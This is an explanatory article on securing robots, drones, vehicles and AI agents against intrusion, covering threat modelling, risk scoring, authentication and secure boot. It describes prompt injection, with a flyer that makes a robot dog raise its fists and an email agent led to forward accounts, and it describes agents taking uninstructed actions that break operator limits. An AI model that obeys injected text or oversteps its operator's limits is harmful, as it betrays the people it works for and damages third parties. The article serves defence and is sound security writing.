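# Securing autonomous systems against hacking: engineering, privacy, standards and law

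## What counts as an intrusion into an autonomous system

An autonomous system is a machine or program that senses or reads its surroundings, decides what to do, and acts without a person approving each step. Self-driving cars, delivery robots and many drones are autonomous systems. So are AI agents, which combine an AI model with the software tools through which it acts, such as an agent that reads a company's email and pays its invoices. An intrusion happens when an outsider gains unauthorised influence over what such a system does, or unauthorised access to what it holds. Defenders draw mostly on ordinary computer security, but an attacker can also manipulate what the system senses or reads, and the system may move a vehicle or make a payment as a result.

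Sheh, Geappen and Harriss (2024), in *Autonomous Cybersecurity and AI Risk Management for Uncrewed Systems*, call a system autonomous only if it makes decisions from its own sensing and computation. They use "automation" for following predefined instructions with only simple deviations, as when a robot stops at an obstacle. An attacker usually has to change an automated system's instructions to misdirect it, but may be able to misdirect an autonomous system by changing only its surroundings.

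### A delivery robot and its points of entry

One example of an autonomous system is a robot the size of a picnic cooler that carries groceries along pavements. Its cameras show what lies ahead, and a satellite receiver gives its position. A language model, an AI program that works with text, uses the order, the customer's note ("leave it by the side gate") and any signs along the way to plan a route and a list of actions. Motors turn the wheels, a lock opens the lid, and the loop of sensing, deciding and acting starts again. A fleet server in the company's data centre assigns the orders, collects video and sends new software to every robot.

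Outsiders can reach this loop at every stage, and they can reach parts of it before the robot leaves the factory.

| Point of entry | What normally arrives there | What an outsider could do |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras and distance sensors | Light and echoes from the street | Place an object that the robot misclassifies |
| Satellite receiver | Faint radio signals from orbit | Broadcast a counterfeit signal (spoofing), so that the robot computes a false position |
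| Bluetooth, Wi-Fi and mobile links | Set-up messages, commands, video | Send commands, listen in, or jam the link |
| Fleet server | Orders, staff log-ins, customer data | Command many robots, or read their recordings |
| Software updates | New programs from the maker and its suppliers | Substitute a different program |
| Training data and bought-in models | Examples from which the robot's models learn | Plant examples that teach a wrong response |
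| Text the planner reads | Delivery notes, signs, web pages | Hide an instruction in the text |
| The casing | A technician's cable | Open it and copy what is inside |

Together, these points make up the robot's attack surface, which is everywhere an outsider can send something to the system or read something from it. Sheh and colleagues compare securing it to securing a room, where a careful survey covers the ceiling and ductwork as well as the locks on the doors and windows. Their example is a police or fire service drone that waits in a rooftop pod and launches itself when a call comes in. Its less obvious entry points include the vendor's cloud service, the link to the dispatch system and several onboard computers that the organisation's IT staff often cannot manage. An attacker who falsified the drone's position could do harm without crashing it, because the footage would enter the organisation's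 records with the wrong location.

Designers deal with an attack surface by drawing trust boundaries, which no data or command should cross until some component has checked it. Unitree's G1 humanoid robot lacked such checks in two places, according to Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026). The robot accepted set-up messages over Bluetooth from anyone nearby, and Unitree's cloud service gave a robot's secret key to any logged-in customer without checking who owned the robot. The researcher Olivier Laflamme combined these gaps with other bugs to gain full control. In July 2026, Unitree added the ownership check, an example of hardening, which means removing or guarding points of attack and limiting what a successful attack can reach.

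Few of the known flaws require physical contact with the machine. In December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, opened a database of publicly disclosed weaknesses in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. Modern Robotics reports that, of the 1,134 flaws assessed, attackers could exploit 897 over a network or from close by, and only 8 required physical contact with the hardware. Of the 255 flaws specific to robots, 167 could be exploited over a network without a login or any action by the user. These counts cover only flaws that researchers found and published, so they partly reflect where researchers look and do not measure how often criminals attack.

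Text, the second-to-last entry point in the table, is the least familiar. The iThome article *【臺灣資安大會直擊】當Physical AI走進現實，一張傳單就可讓機器人出拳攻擊* describes a demonstration by the security firm VicOne at a Taiwanese security conference in 2026. VicOne used a robot dog running a model that turns pictures and words into movements. The dog normally made a heart sign at a picture of a smiling woman, but raised its fists when researchers laid a flyer containing bold phrases about combat posture over the picture. VicOne sells robot security and had trained the dog for the demonstration, so the result shows that such an attack can work but is little evidence of how many commercial robots are vulnerable.

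### What defenders protect, and from whom

Security engineers sort the harm from an intrusion under three properties. The draft AI cybersecurity standard prEN 18282, published by the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC as *Artificial intelligence* (2026), gives the usual definitions. Confidentiality means that information does not reach unauthorised people, organisations or processes; for the delivery robot, that covers its video and its customers' addresses. Integrity is "accuracy and completeness", and a robot with a false position has lost it. Availability means that an authorised party can reach and use the system on demand. For a machine crossing a road, this includes the operator's ability to stop it. Spain's cyber security agency has published a flaw in the Ghost Robotics Vision 60, a four-legged robot, through which an attacker on the local network could cut off the operator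 and prevent them from taking back control.

Safety is protection against accidents, while security is protection against an adversary. Suppose the delivery robot has two independent obstacle sensors, each of which fails on one trip in a thousand. Both will fail together on about one trip in a million, which a safety engineer might accept. That estimate doesn't apply to an attacker who knows how to blind both sensors, because the attacker can do so on any trip and can choose a dangerous moment, such as when the robot is at a busy crossing. In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment firm that serves US intelligence agencies, makes the same distinction between AI incidents. It classes data drift (a gradual change in the data a model meets) and user error as unintentional, and data poisoning and hidden backdoors as intentional.

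Privacy is a separate matter, because the people who threaten it may be entitled to run the system. For example, Energize Lab, which makes the companion robot Eiliko, ran a service that analysed conversations and built profiles of users, with their ages, relationships and personality traits. That raises a privacy question even if no outsider ever sees a profile. The service also failed to keep data confidential. *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (TechSpot, 2026), citing an investigation by The Verge, reports that an outside researcher, Sammy Azdoufal, could reach 13 million conversations.

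### Cryptography, models and standards

Encryption protects confidentiality by scrambling a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A digital signature protects integrity. The robot's maker computes the signature from an update and a private key that it keeps secret. The robot checks the signature with a matching public key, and the check fails if anyone has altered a single character of the update. A valid signature shows which key signed the update, but not that the update is harmless or that nobody stole the key. Both techniques rely on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, and AI has recently put some of them in doubt. On 2 December 2026, the White House cyber office and two US security agencies announced in their *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances* that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography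 now in use, though they saw no immediate and widespread threat. A day later the US standards institute, NIST (2026), expressed confidence in its standards for post-quantum algorithms, which are meant to withstand quantum computers, and urged organisations to adopt them faster. Neither statement names the affected algorithms. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, adds that NIST's assurance appears to concern research that the AI company Anthropic had already published, not the undisclosed findings.

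A trained model is a program whose behaviour comes largely from examples. Sheh and colleagues explain this with a machine that catches balls. One version contains the equations of motion, including a term for gravity that an engineer can read and change. Another is trained on thousands of throws, adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts well. None of the weights is labelled "gravity", so an engineer cannot inspect them line by line for signs of tampering. A thief who copies the file of weights can still run or alter the model. A language model is a model trained on very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. The operator's orders and a stranger's note both reach it as text, so the robot's planner can mistake one for the other.

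Regulators and courts can enforce the duties a law creates. A standard is a technical document that sets out a committee's agreed way of doing something, and using it is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. Article 15(5) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to make them resilient against unauthorised third parties, and leaves most of the detail to standards. Once the European Commission cites a finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a product meeting the standard also meets the legal requirements the standard covers. prEN 18282 supports Article 15(5) but has not reached that stage. According to the warning on its cover, it is not yet a European Standard and may change without notice.

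### Where the line falls

The CEN/CENELEC drafters, following a recital of the AI Act, define cybersecurity for AI systems as resilience against "malicious third parties exploiting the system's vulnerabilities", but their introduction refers to "unauthorized third parties". The second wording is the better test because engineers have to keep out everyone without authority, whatever their motives, though malice may matter to a prosecutor. Azdoufal, for example, was apparently not malicious, but nobody whose conversations he could read had given him permission.

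A second official text describes incidents that no intruder directs. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance for organisations that train and test advanced AI agents, introduces the "SI control incident". SI stands for super intelligence, the US agencies' current name for what others call AI. In such an incident, an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions, which neither its operator nor any adversary directed, and these compromise the limits the operator has set.

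Five cases show how these definitions work.

Altering a speed sign so that a car's camera misreads it is an intrusion, even if the attacker never touches the car or its network, because the attacker gains unauthorised influence over what the car does. If a band pastes a concert poster on the same sign and the car makes the same mistake, the failure is a safety problem because there is no adversary. The camera receives much the same image in both cases, and the car has to cope with both.

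An agent sorting a company's email reads a hidden instruction to forward the accounts, and obeys. This is an intrusion, called indirect prompt injection, even though the attacker stole no password and changed no software. NIST, NSA and CISA count the agent's action as instructed because an adversary directed it, and they treat actions from a deliberately backdoored model the same way. A harder case arises when a colleague innocently asks human readers to "send this to everyone" and the agent complies against its operator's rules. No adversary was involved, so the event looks more like a control incident.

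A thief who logs in to the fleet server with a dispatcher's stolen but valid password is an intruder, even though every technical check passes. The password is only evidence of the dispatcher's authority, and stealing it does not transfer that authority. A narrow reading of the European definition might exclude this case because the thief exploited no vulnerability, but the drafters separately define an attack to include any attempt to "make unauthorized use of an asset".

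An owner who modifies their own car is not a third party, so the modification is not an intrusion, although it may break safety rules or a contract. Whether an act is an intrusion can depend on who owns the device. A researcher known as tokay0 found that the digital certificate inside one Shark robot vacuum could be used to command others, and tested this on two vacuums he had bought. Sending the same command to a neighbour's vacuum would have been an intrusion. A car's previous owner would also be intruding if they sent it a command through an app that still worked after the sale.

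**When an agent breaks a restriction with no attacker involved**, the event is a control incident. The agencies describe the AI system as the source of the trouble in a control incident, and a system or its information as the target in a cybersecurity incident. One event can be both. If an agent breaks into another company's server without direction from anyone, that company has suffered an intrusion and the agent's operator has lost control of the agent. Other control incidents, such as an unauthorised payment, may involve no break-in.

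The operator often sees only the forbidden action at first and has to work out later whether anyone instructed the agent to take it. Some defences help in either case, above all least privilege, which means giving an agent only the permissions its current task needs.

### Why autonomy raises the stakes

A hijacked autonomous system usually acts at once, whereas a human clerk might telephone to check a strange order. It also acts with its owner's authority, so a delivery robot can open its lid and enter buildings that admit it, and an email agent can spend money. Sheh and colleagues call such technology a "risk multiplier" because human oversight shrinks as connections to other systems grow. They add that an attacker may target a drone only because it is the least-protected device on an organisation's network.

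An attack can do still more damage when it spreads across a fleet. Azdoufal remotely rewrote the memory of a reporter's Eiliko, which then called the reporter by the wrong name and insisted that the Earth was flat. He told The Verge that an attacker could make similar changes to all 68,000 robots at once, though he demonstrated it on only one. Laflamme believes that a compromised G1 could pass the attack to the next G1 within Bluetooth range, which he tested with two robots in a room. A shared server can expose a whole fleet, but fixing the server can also protect it. SharkNinja, the maker of the vacuums, corrected the certificate permissions on its cloud service in July 2026 without owners having to install anything.

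## Deciding which attacks to defend against

A company that runs a hundred delivery robots cannot guard every entry point equally well, so its engineers have to decide which attacks to defend against first. They usually begin with a threat model, a written account of what they are protecting, who might attack it, and what they assume those attackers can and cannot do. They then rate each attack by the harm it would cause and the effort it would take to carry out.

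### Threat models

*Cybersecurity Objectives for Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (Bannour, Cassou-Mounat and colleagues) takes its scheme from the Common Criteria, an international framework for evaluating security products. The scheme combines the threats to a system's assets, the policies the system has to enforce, such as legal requirements, and the assumptions behind the evaluation. One system the paper examines is a control centre from which staff can drive a vehicle remotely. Its possible attackers include people on the internet, people who intercept or send messages between the centre and the vehicles, people nearby, and rogue users.

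Suppose the delivery company has such a centre, where an operator can steer a robot stuck at a kerb. The assets then include the drive commands as well as the video and the customers' addresses. Breier and Hou note in *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026) that engineers easily overlook the owner as an attacker. A car's owner has unlimited time with it and can endanger other people, for example by defeating the speed limiter. Breier and Hou also include an analyst who buys a unit of the same type on the parts market and studies it in a laboratory. For the delivery company, this could be someone who bought a retired robot at auction.

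The company's list of assumptions might state that operators log in with physical security keys, so a stolen password alone is not enough to get in, and that no attacker can forge a message protected by current cryptography. Engineers write these assumptions down because if one turns out to be false, they have to reconsider every decision that relied on it. The recent AI discoveries about cryptography have already cast doubt on the second assumption.

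### From asset to treatment

Carmakers follow a procedure called threat analysis and risk assessment, set out in ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021). The standard covers only mass-produced road vehicles, but the maker of a pavement robot can borrow the method. Carmakers can use the documents from the assessment as evidence under UN Regulation 155, which makes cybersecurity management a condition of approval for new vehicle types.

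*Risk Assessment Graphs* (Unger, Arzoglou and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure step by step. The team first lists the assets and the property of each that needs protection. For the robot, one asset is the drive command, and the property is integrity, since the robot should obey only its operator. A damage scenario describes the harm that follows if the property fails. In this case, the robot rolls off the kerb into traffic and a cyclist hits it. A threat scenario describes how the property could fail, for example when an outsider sends a forged command and the robot accepts it. An attack path is a sequence of steps that would bring about the threat scenario, and one scenario often has several paths.

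The team rates the impact of each damage scenario on safety, finances, operations and privacy, using a scale from negligible to severe. It rates the feasibility of each attack path from very low to high. If several paths lead to the same threat scenario, the easiest path sets the rating. Impact and feasibility together give a risk value from 1 to 5, for which the standard offers this example matrix:

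| Feasibility | Negligible impact | Moderate impact | Major impact | Severe impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Medium | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Low | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Very low | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Finally, the company chooses how to treat the risk. It can avoid the risk by removing its source, reduce it with a defence, share it through a contract or insurance, or retain it. In Breier and Hou's experience, organisations commonly reduce risks with a value of 3 or more.

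### Scoring how hard an attack is

An annex to the standard describes three ways to rate feasibility. The simplest depends only on where the attacker has to be. An attack over a network rates high, and one that needs physical access rates very low. Another uses part of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams apply to software flaws. Breier and Hou show that both methods rate every physical attack very low, even one that reads a fleet-wide key through a debug port the maker forgot to close.

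The attack-potential method is more detailed. The team scores each attack on five factors and adds up the scores. A higher total means the attack is harder to carry out.

| Factor | Example values |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to 1 day 0; 1 week 1; 1 month 4; 6 months 17; longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; several experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the item | Public 0; restricted 3; confidential 7; strictly confidential 11 |
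| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; custom-built 7; several custom-built 9 |

A total of 0 to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. Elapsed time includes the time needed to find a weakness and to develop and carry out the attack. Knowledge of the item depends on how closely the maker guards the information the attacker needs. The window of opportunity depends on how easily and for how long the attacker can reach the target.

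The points rise unevenly. An attack that takes two months scores 13 points more for time than one that takes three weeks, enough to change its feasibility rating by two levels. The information an attack requires also matters a great deal. In *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434*, ud din and Ahmed (2026) compared two attacks on a simulated lane-keeping system, one that required the maker's confidential design data and one that did not. Both pushed the car about 1.25 metres off course. The first scored 21 points, or low feasibility. The second scored 7 points fewer for knowledge and 3 fewer each for time and expertise, which brought its total to 8, or high feasibility.

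### A forged command to the delivery robot

In the company's first design, the robot obeys any drive command in the right format, without checking who sent it. An outsider might need up to a month to prepare the attack (4 points) and the skills of an expert (6). Breier and Hou add no points for secrets that an attacker could recover from a purchased unit, so the knowledge required scores 0. The robots use public streets, but each stays within radio range for only a few minutes, so the window of opportunity is rated easy (1) instead of unlimited. Standard equipment is enough (0). The total is 11, which means high feasibility.

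A robot in the road could kill a cyclist, so the impact is severe and the risk value is 5, the highest possible. The company could avoid the risk by removing remote driving, but staff would have to walk to every stuck robot. Insurance would pay compensation without making the accident less likely. The company decides to reduce the risk with message authentication. Each command carries a code that only a holder of the robot's secret key can compute, and the robot ignores commands without a valid code.

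The easiest remaining path the team can find runs through the command server, which holds the keys. The team estimates that breaking in would take an expert (6) up to six months (17). The attacker would need restricted information about the company's network (3) and could reach the server only through staff connections, a moderate window of opportunity (4). Standard equipment would again be enough (0). The total is 30, so feasibility is very low and the risk value falls to 2. The company retains this risk, records its reasons and monitors whether they still hold.

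An attacker could also take a robot apart to extract its key. If every robot has its own key, the attacker gains nothing by doing this, because anyone with physical access to a robot can already push it into the road. Breier and Hou call an attack path inherently dominated when another attack, which is at least as easy and which the maker cannot prevent, does the same harm. The path is no longer dominated if all the robots share one key, because an attacker could then use the key from a retired robot to command the whole fleet. Breier and Hou's reference scores for repeating a known attack on an unprotected chip are 1 for time, 3 for expertise and 4 for equipment. With a retired robot, the window of opportunity is unlimited and adds no points, so the total is 8 and the risk value goes back up to 5.

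### Why the scores can mislead

Unlike random failures of the robot's obstacle sensors, attacks have no stable rate. The attack-potential method avoids part of this problem by measuring effort instead of probability, but effort can also change suddenly. Breier and Hou score one attack on a chip's check of its own software at 27 points for the first person to attempt it, but at only 11 for an owner who repeats it after the method has been published. The attack's feasibility therefore rises from very low to high without any change to the chip.

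Attackers also look for the weakest point. Basing the rating on the easiest path accounts for this, but only among the paths the team has thought of. The delivery company could reduce its forged-command risk to 2 and still lose control of its robots through a supplier's maintenance account that nobody had listed.

A single discovered attack may work against every robot in the fleet, and the matrix barely accounts for this. One robot in traffic already counts as a severe impact with a possible risk value of 5, and a hundred cannot score higher. Breier and Hou examined ten published attacks on car components. Eight of them yielded secrets or software shared across many units, or defeated a check on which other defences depended. They chose the ten themselves, and all had succeeded, so eight in ten is not an estimate for attacks in general.

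The standard risk value also doesn't account for whether an attack would be detected. In ud din and Ahmed's study, a hard-to-detect attack scored 5, and so did a crude one that sent random readings, which the best detectors flagged 99.9% of the time. They propose a correction based on the share of the attack that the best detector misses, which lowers the scores to 4.91 and 1.01, respectively. The correction makes sense only if an alarm brings the vehicle to a safe stop in time, and in their simulation the random readings still pushed the car almost 25 metres off course.

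Different teams can also score the same attack differently. *A Comparative Analysis of UNECE WP.29 R155 and ISO/SAE 21434* describes two hypothetical manufacturers assessing the same tyre-pressure system. One leaves out eavesdropping and finds a minor risk, while the other includes it, finds a major risk and adds a further defence. Both comply with the standard, which sets no minimum threshold, and both would probably get their vehicles approved. In the survey behind *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023), almost half the respondents considered CVSS scores inconsistent. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) found that prominent scoring systems also disagree widely with each other, partly because some measure severity and others predict whether attackers will use a flaw, so switching systems may only produce a different answer.

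### What the scores are still useful for

The company has a limited budget, so it has to rank its risks. A ranking can be right even if the scores are quite inaccurate. For instance, the team could have overestimated the server attack by 5 points, and the attack's rating would be the same. Comparisons are most reliable when one team has scored all the attacks on the same scale, and Costantino and colleagues' example shows why comparisons between companies are less reliable.

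Scoring also leaves a record that other people can challenge. A reviewer who doubts the 30 points for the command server can ask why the team expects the attack to take more than a month. One respondent to the CVSS survey disliked the scoring but still liked the system "for the questions it asks". Breier and Hou also ask for evidence behind the answers. Where the risk is serious enough, a team that claims a chip can resist tampering gets no credit until it has an evaluation or test results to show it.

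When the odds of an attack change, the usual response is to reassess. Breier and Hou would reopen a decision when the design or the expected attackers change, when the team adds a key or a security check to its inventory, or when somebody publishes an attack on a similar component. Language models can do some of this work. *GARAGE* (2026) ran 320 experiments to test whether models could reconstruct the paths of four real attacks on vehicles without direct knowledge of them. Commercial models averaged 59 out of 100. They did worst at working out how an attacker would run code on the target, and experts who knew the system still had to judge feasibility. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

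These replies justify using scores to set priorities and record the reasons for them, but they don't give the company grounds to treat a risk value of 2 as a forecast that nobody will attack its robots.

### Recalculating for attackers who use AI

AI can reduce both the time and the expertise that an attack requires. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures this by testing models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practice attacks. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to take over a small, weakly defended company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by 1 December two OpenAI models had solved a much harder range in every completed run. That range had stronger security controls, and its designers had not deliberately planted a way in. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.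 AISI had disabled the models' safeguards against misuse, so the result shows the models' capabilities but not whether the public versions would carry out such attacks.

Models' hacking ability had been growing quickly for some time. Researchers measure it by the length of the tasks that models can complete, counted in the hours a human expert would need. In February AISI estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm that worked with ten security professionals, estimated 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that models also got further on two test ranges, one of them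 an industrial control system, each time the testers multiplied the computing power, with no sign of levelling off.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is more recent and less dramatic. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests over the summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. By late November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the attackers' costs had fallen, but none of the weaknesses they used were new.

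AISI does not report its results as ISO/SAE 21434 points, so converting them takes judgement. Suppose AI cuts the time needed to attack the company's command server from up to six months to up to one month, and a proficient person can now do what once took an expert. The time score then falls from 17 points to 4, and the expertise score from 6 to 3. This lowers the total from 30 to 14, which raises feasibility to medium and the risk value from 2 to 4.

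| | No authentication | Authentication added | Same defence, attacker uses AI | Server also harder to reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 4 | 17 | 4 | 4 |
| Expertise | 6 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Knowledge | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Window | 1 | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| Equipment | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 30 | 14 | 20 |
| Feasibility | High | Very low | Medium | Low |
| Risk value (severe impact) | 5 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

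Most of the change comes from the time an attack takes. If AI lowered only the expertise needed, the total would be 27 and the risk value would stay at 2. If it cut the time to a week, the total would be 11 and the risk value would reach 5. For the original robot, which had no authentication, the total would fall from 11 to 5 if an attacker needed only a week and moderate skill. Its risk value was already 5, so the matrix would not show that the attack had become easier.

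Defenders can use AI too, and each flaw they fix before attackers find it makes the attackers' search longer. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the Linux kernel project patched more than a thousand flaws in a single month. However, Dave Chismon of the NCSC argues that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can.

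AI has less effect on the window of opportunity, because a model cannot attack a server it cannot reach. If the company cuts the server's outside connections and allows access only from the control room, the window is rated difficult (10 points), the total rises to 20 and the risk value falls to 3. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the NCSC gave similar advice after the December test, telling IT teams to expose less to the internet. The company can also reduce the impact. If the robot itself blocks any command to leave the pavement except at a crossing, the team might lower the impact rating from severe to major, which would bring the risk value down to 2.

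How soon the company needs to do this depends partly on open-weight models, which anyone can download and strip of safeguards. In July 2026 AISI estimated that these models were four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber ability. If that gap holds, by about the middle of 2027 open-weight models will have the ability that AISI measured in December, so the company should already use the lower scores for any robot it expects to run beyond then.

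## Who may command the machine and change its software

The delivery company reduced the risk of forged commands by giving each robot a secret key and having the robot ignore any drive command without a valid code. The code shows who sent the command (authentication). The robot must also check whether that sender may give that order (authorisation) and whether the order is new or a recording of an old one (freshness).

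Opening the lid safely requires checks of authentication, authorisation and freshness. A stranger who sends "open" should fail authentication. A technician whose account exists only to read battery levels should fail authorisation. A thief might record the signal that opened the lid for one customer and play it back at the next stop. The replayed message is genuine and unaltered, so only a freshness check will stop it. Software updates need these checks even more, because new software can remove every other check in the machine.

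### Takeovers and the missing checks

*Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces*, a 2011 paper by Stephen Checkoway, Damon McCoy and colleagues, was an early study of how outsiders could take over an ordinary car remotely. One route was through the car's built-in mobile phone unit. To authenticate a caller, the unit sent a random number, called a challenge, and expected a reply that only the carmaker's call centre could compute. But the random number generator restarted from the same value whenever the unit powered up, so challenges often repeated and an attacker could reuse a recorded reply. For roughly one challenge in 256, the unit also accepted certain wrong replies.

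Four years later Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek cut the power of a Jeep Cherokee on a motorway near St Louis, from a house miles away, with a *Wired* reporter at the wheel. The Jeep lacked checks at three points in a row. Its entertainment system took commands from the mobile network without authenticating the sender. The chip that joined this system to the car's internal network accepted new software without a signature. The computers that controlled the car then acted on messages without checking where they came from. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles and posted USB sticks to their owners because it could not send the repair over the air.

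The flaws that Olivier Laflamme found in Unitree's G1 humanoid, which he published as *UniBLEed* on 27 August 2026, include failures of both authentication and authorisation. The open Bluetooth set-up lacked authentication. VulnCheck's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack* classifies it that way, along with a programming error that let a message overflow the memory reserved for it. The cloud service that gave out robots' secret keys required customers to log in but failed at authorisation, because it did not check whether they owned the robot. Laflamme also found a second, independent route of attack that starts from the local network, according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026).

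Unitree had received a warning about the same set-up feature a year earlier. IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* describes UniPwn, a flaw that Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed in September 2025. It affected two of Unitree's four-legged models and two of its humanoids, and an infected robot could infect others within Bluetooth range. Laflamme reports that Unitree released new G1 software on 1 September 2026 that should block his Bluetooth attack, though Modern Robotics notes that he has not tested the update.

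An attacker may be able to command a machine through its maker's servers, without contacting the machine directly. In 2024 Sam Curry and three other researchers reported that Kia's computer system for dealers let outsiders register as dealers. An outsider who knew the number plate of a stranger's car could then add themselves as a user and locate, unlock and start the car. Kia fixed the flaw before the researchers published. Better authentication in the car would not have prevented the attack, because the commands came from Kia's servers.

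### Proving who sent a command, and when

A defence against both forged and replayed commands is challenge-response, the method that the car in the 2011 study used badly. For the delivery robot it works like this:

1. The fleet server tells the robot that it has a command.
2. The robot picks an unpredictable number that it has never used before and sends it to the server.
3. The server computes a code from that number, the command and the robot's secret key, and sends back the command and the code.
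4. The robot computes the code for itself, acts only if the two match, and discards the number.

Replaying a recorded exchange fails because the robot picks a different number each time, and an altered command is rejected because its code no longer matches. The robot still needs a list of which commands each sender may give, since a valid code from the battery technician should not open the lid.

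Each delivery robot should have its own key, because anyone who extracted a shared key from one robot could use it against the whole fleet. Makris and Finisterre found that the affected Unitree models relied on the same built-in keys. The delivery company can also have the server sign commands with a private key and store only the matching public key in the robot, so that someone who takes the robot apart finds nothing that would let them forge a command.

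Challenge-response requires a round trip for every command, which is awkward for a drone with a weak radio link. Many drones use MAVLink, a protocol for messages between a drone and its ground station. Its first version had no authentication, so a drone would carry out any well-formed command it received. The second version added optional signing, which protects a drone only if it is switched on. Each signed message carries a timestamp and a 48-bit code computed from the message, the timestamp and a secret key that both ends share. The receiver rejects a message if its timestamp is no later than the last one from that sender. Signing doesn't hide the message's contents.

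Signing also can't help much once an attacker controls a drone that holds a valid key. *Hacking a drone to attack the hive or control station* (Laskov, 2026) summarises a talk in which the researcher Nick Aleks proposed infecting one drone and using it to attack the rest of the fleet or the ground station, which already accept its messages. Giving each drone its own key would stop the infected drone from posing as another, but the ground station would still have to treat the contents of its messages as untrusted input and check their length and format before using them.

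### Codes on a vehicle's internal network

The small computers inside a car share a network called the CAN bus. A CAN message has a label for its contents, such as wheel speed, but no proof of who sent it. Any computer on the bus can therefore send any message, and Miller and Valasek relied on this when they attacked the Jeep through its entertainment system. Some messages repeat a hundred times a second, too often for the receiver to challenge the sender each time, so carmakers that protect the bus add an authentication code and a counter to each message. AUTOSAR, an industry partnership that writes common software specifications for cars, calls this Secure Onboard Communication.

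Limited space is the main difficulty in authenticating CAN messages. A classic CAN message holds 8 bytes of data. One AUTOSAR profile uses 3 of them for the message authentication code, which it shortens from 128 bits to the first 24, and 1 for the counter.

One byte can count only to 255, so both ends keep the full counter in memory and each message carries only the last byte. If the receiver has accepted message 1,000, whose last byte is 232, and the next message carries 233, the receiver treats it as number 1,001 and checks the code on that basis. An attacker who replays message 998 sends the byte 230. Because the counter only goes up, the receiver treats the replay as the next number ending in that byte, which is 1,254. The check fails because the recorded code was computed for 998.

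Shortening the code makes it easier to guess. A random guess at an *n*-bit code has one chance in 2ⁿ of being right. Genuine messages keep moving the counter forward, so a wrong guess doesn't help with the next one, and the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − 2⁻ⁿ)ᵏ. The following results assume a hundred guesses a second.

| Code length | Chance that one guess works | Time until success is as likely as not |
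|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 1 in 65,536 | About 8 minutes |
| 24 bits | 1 in 16.8 million | About 32 hours |
| 32 bits | 1 in 4.3 billion | About 345 days |
| 48 bits (MAVLink) | 1 in 281 trillion | About 62,000 years |

A single forged message accepted after thirty-two hours of attempts may change a brake request for only a hundredth of a second before a genuine one replaces it. The 24-bit code is weaker protection for a message with a lasting effect, such as "unlock the doors". If the receiver stopped accepting messages after a few wrong codes, an attacker could send wrong codes on purpose to block the brakes' own messages. It is safer to raise an alarm and limit how many attempts the receiver will process. Newer versions of the bus carry up to 64 bytes per message, which leaves room for longer codes.

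### Secure boot

None of these checks works if an attacker has replaced the program that performs them. Secure boot protects that program through a chain of signature checks each time the machine starts.

When the delivery robot powers up, its processor first runs a small program that the chip's maker fixed permanently in the silicon. That program holds a fingerprint, or hash, of the robot maker's public key, which is a short number computed from the key that changes if the key changes. The program uses the key to check the signature on the next program, the bootloader, and runs it only if the check passes. The bootloader checks the operating system in the same way, and the operating system checks the driving software and the files that hold its AI models. If any program skips its check, an attacker can replace all the software that loads after it. The Jeep's chip made no such check, so it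 ran the researchers' software.

Old versions of the driving software still have valid signatures, even those with known flaws. Many chips therefore contain a counter that can only increase, and refuse to start software whose version number is lower than the counter. Secure boot checks programs only before they run, so an attacker who exploits a memory error in a running program can stay in control until the next restart, and can return afterwards if the error remains.

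The fixed first link can contain mistakes. Modern Robotics reports that Anthropic's Claude models found a flaw in Caliptra, an open-source security chip design. Its developers have since patched the design, but a robot maker can do less about a flaw in chips it has already shipped. Signature checks also prevent owners from installing their own software, which raises separate legal questions.

### Signed updates and the separation of keys

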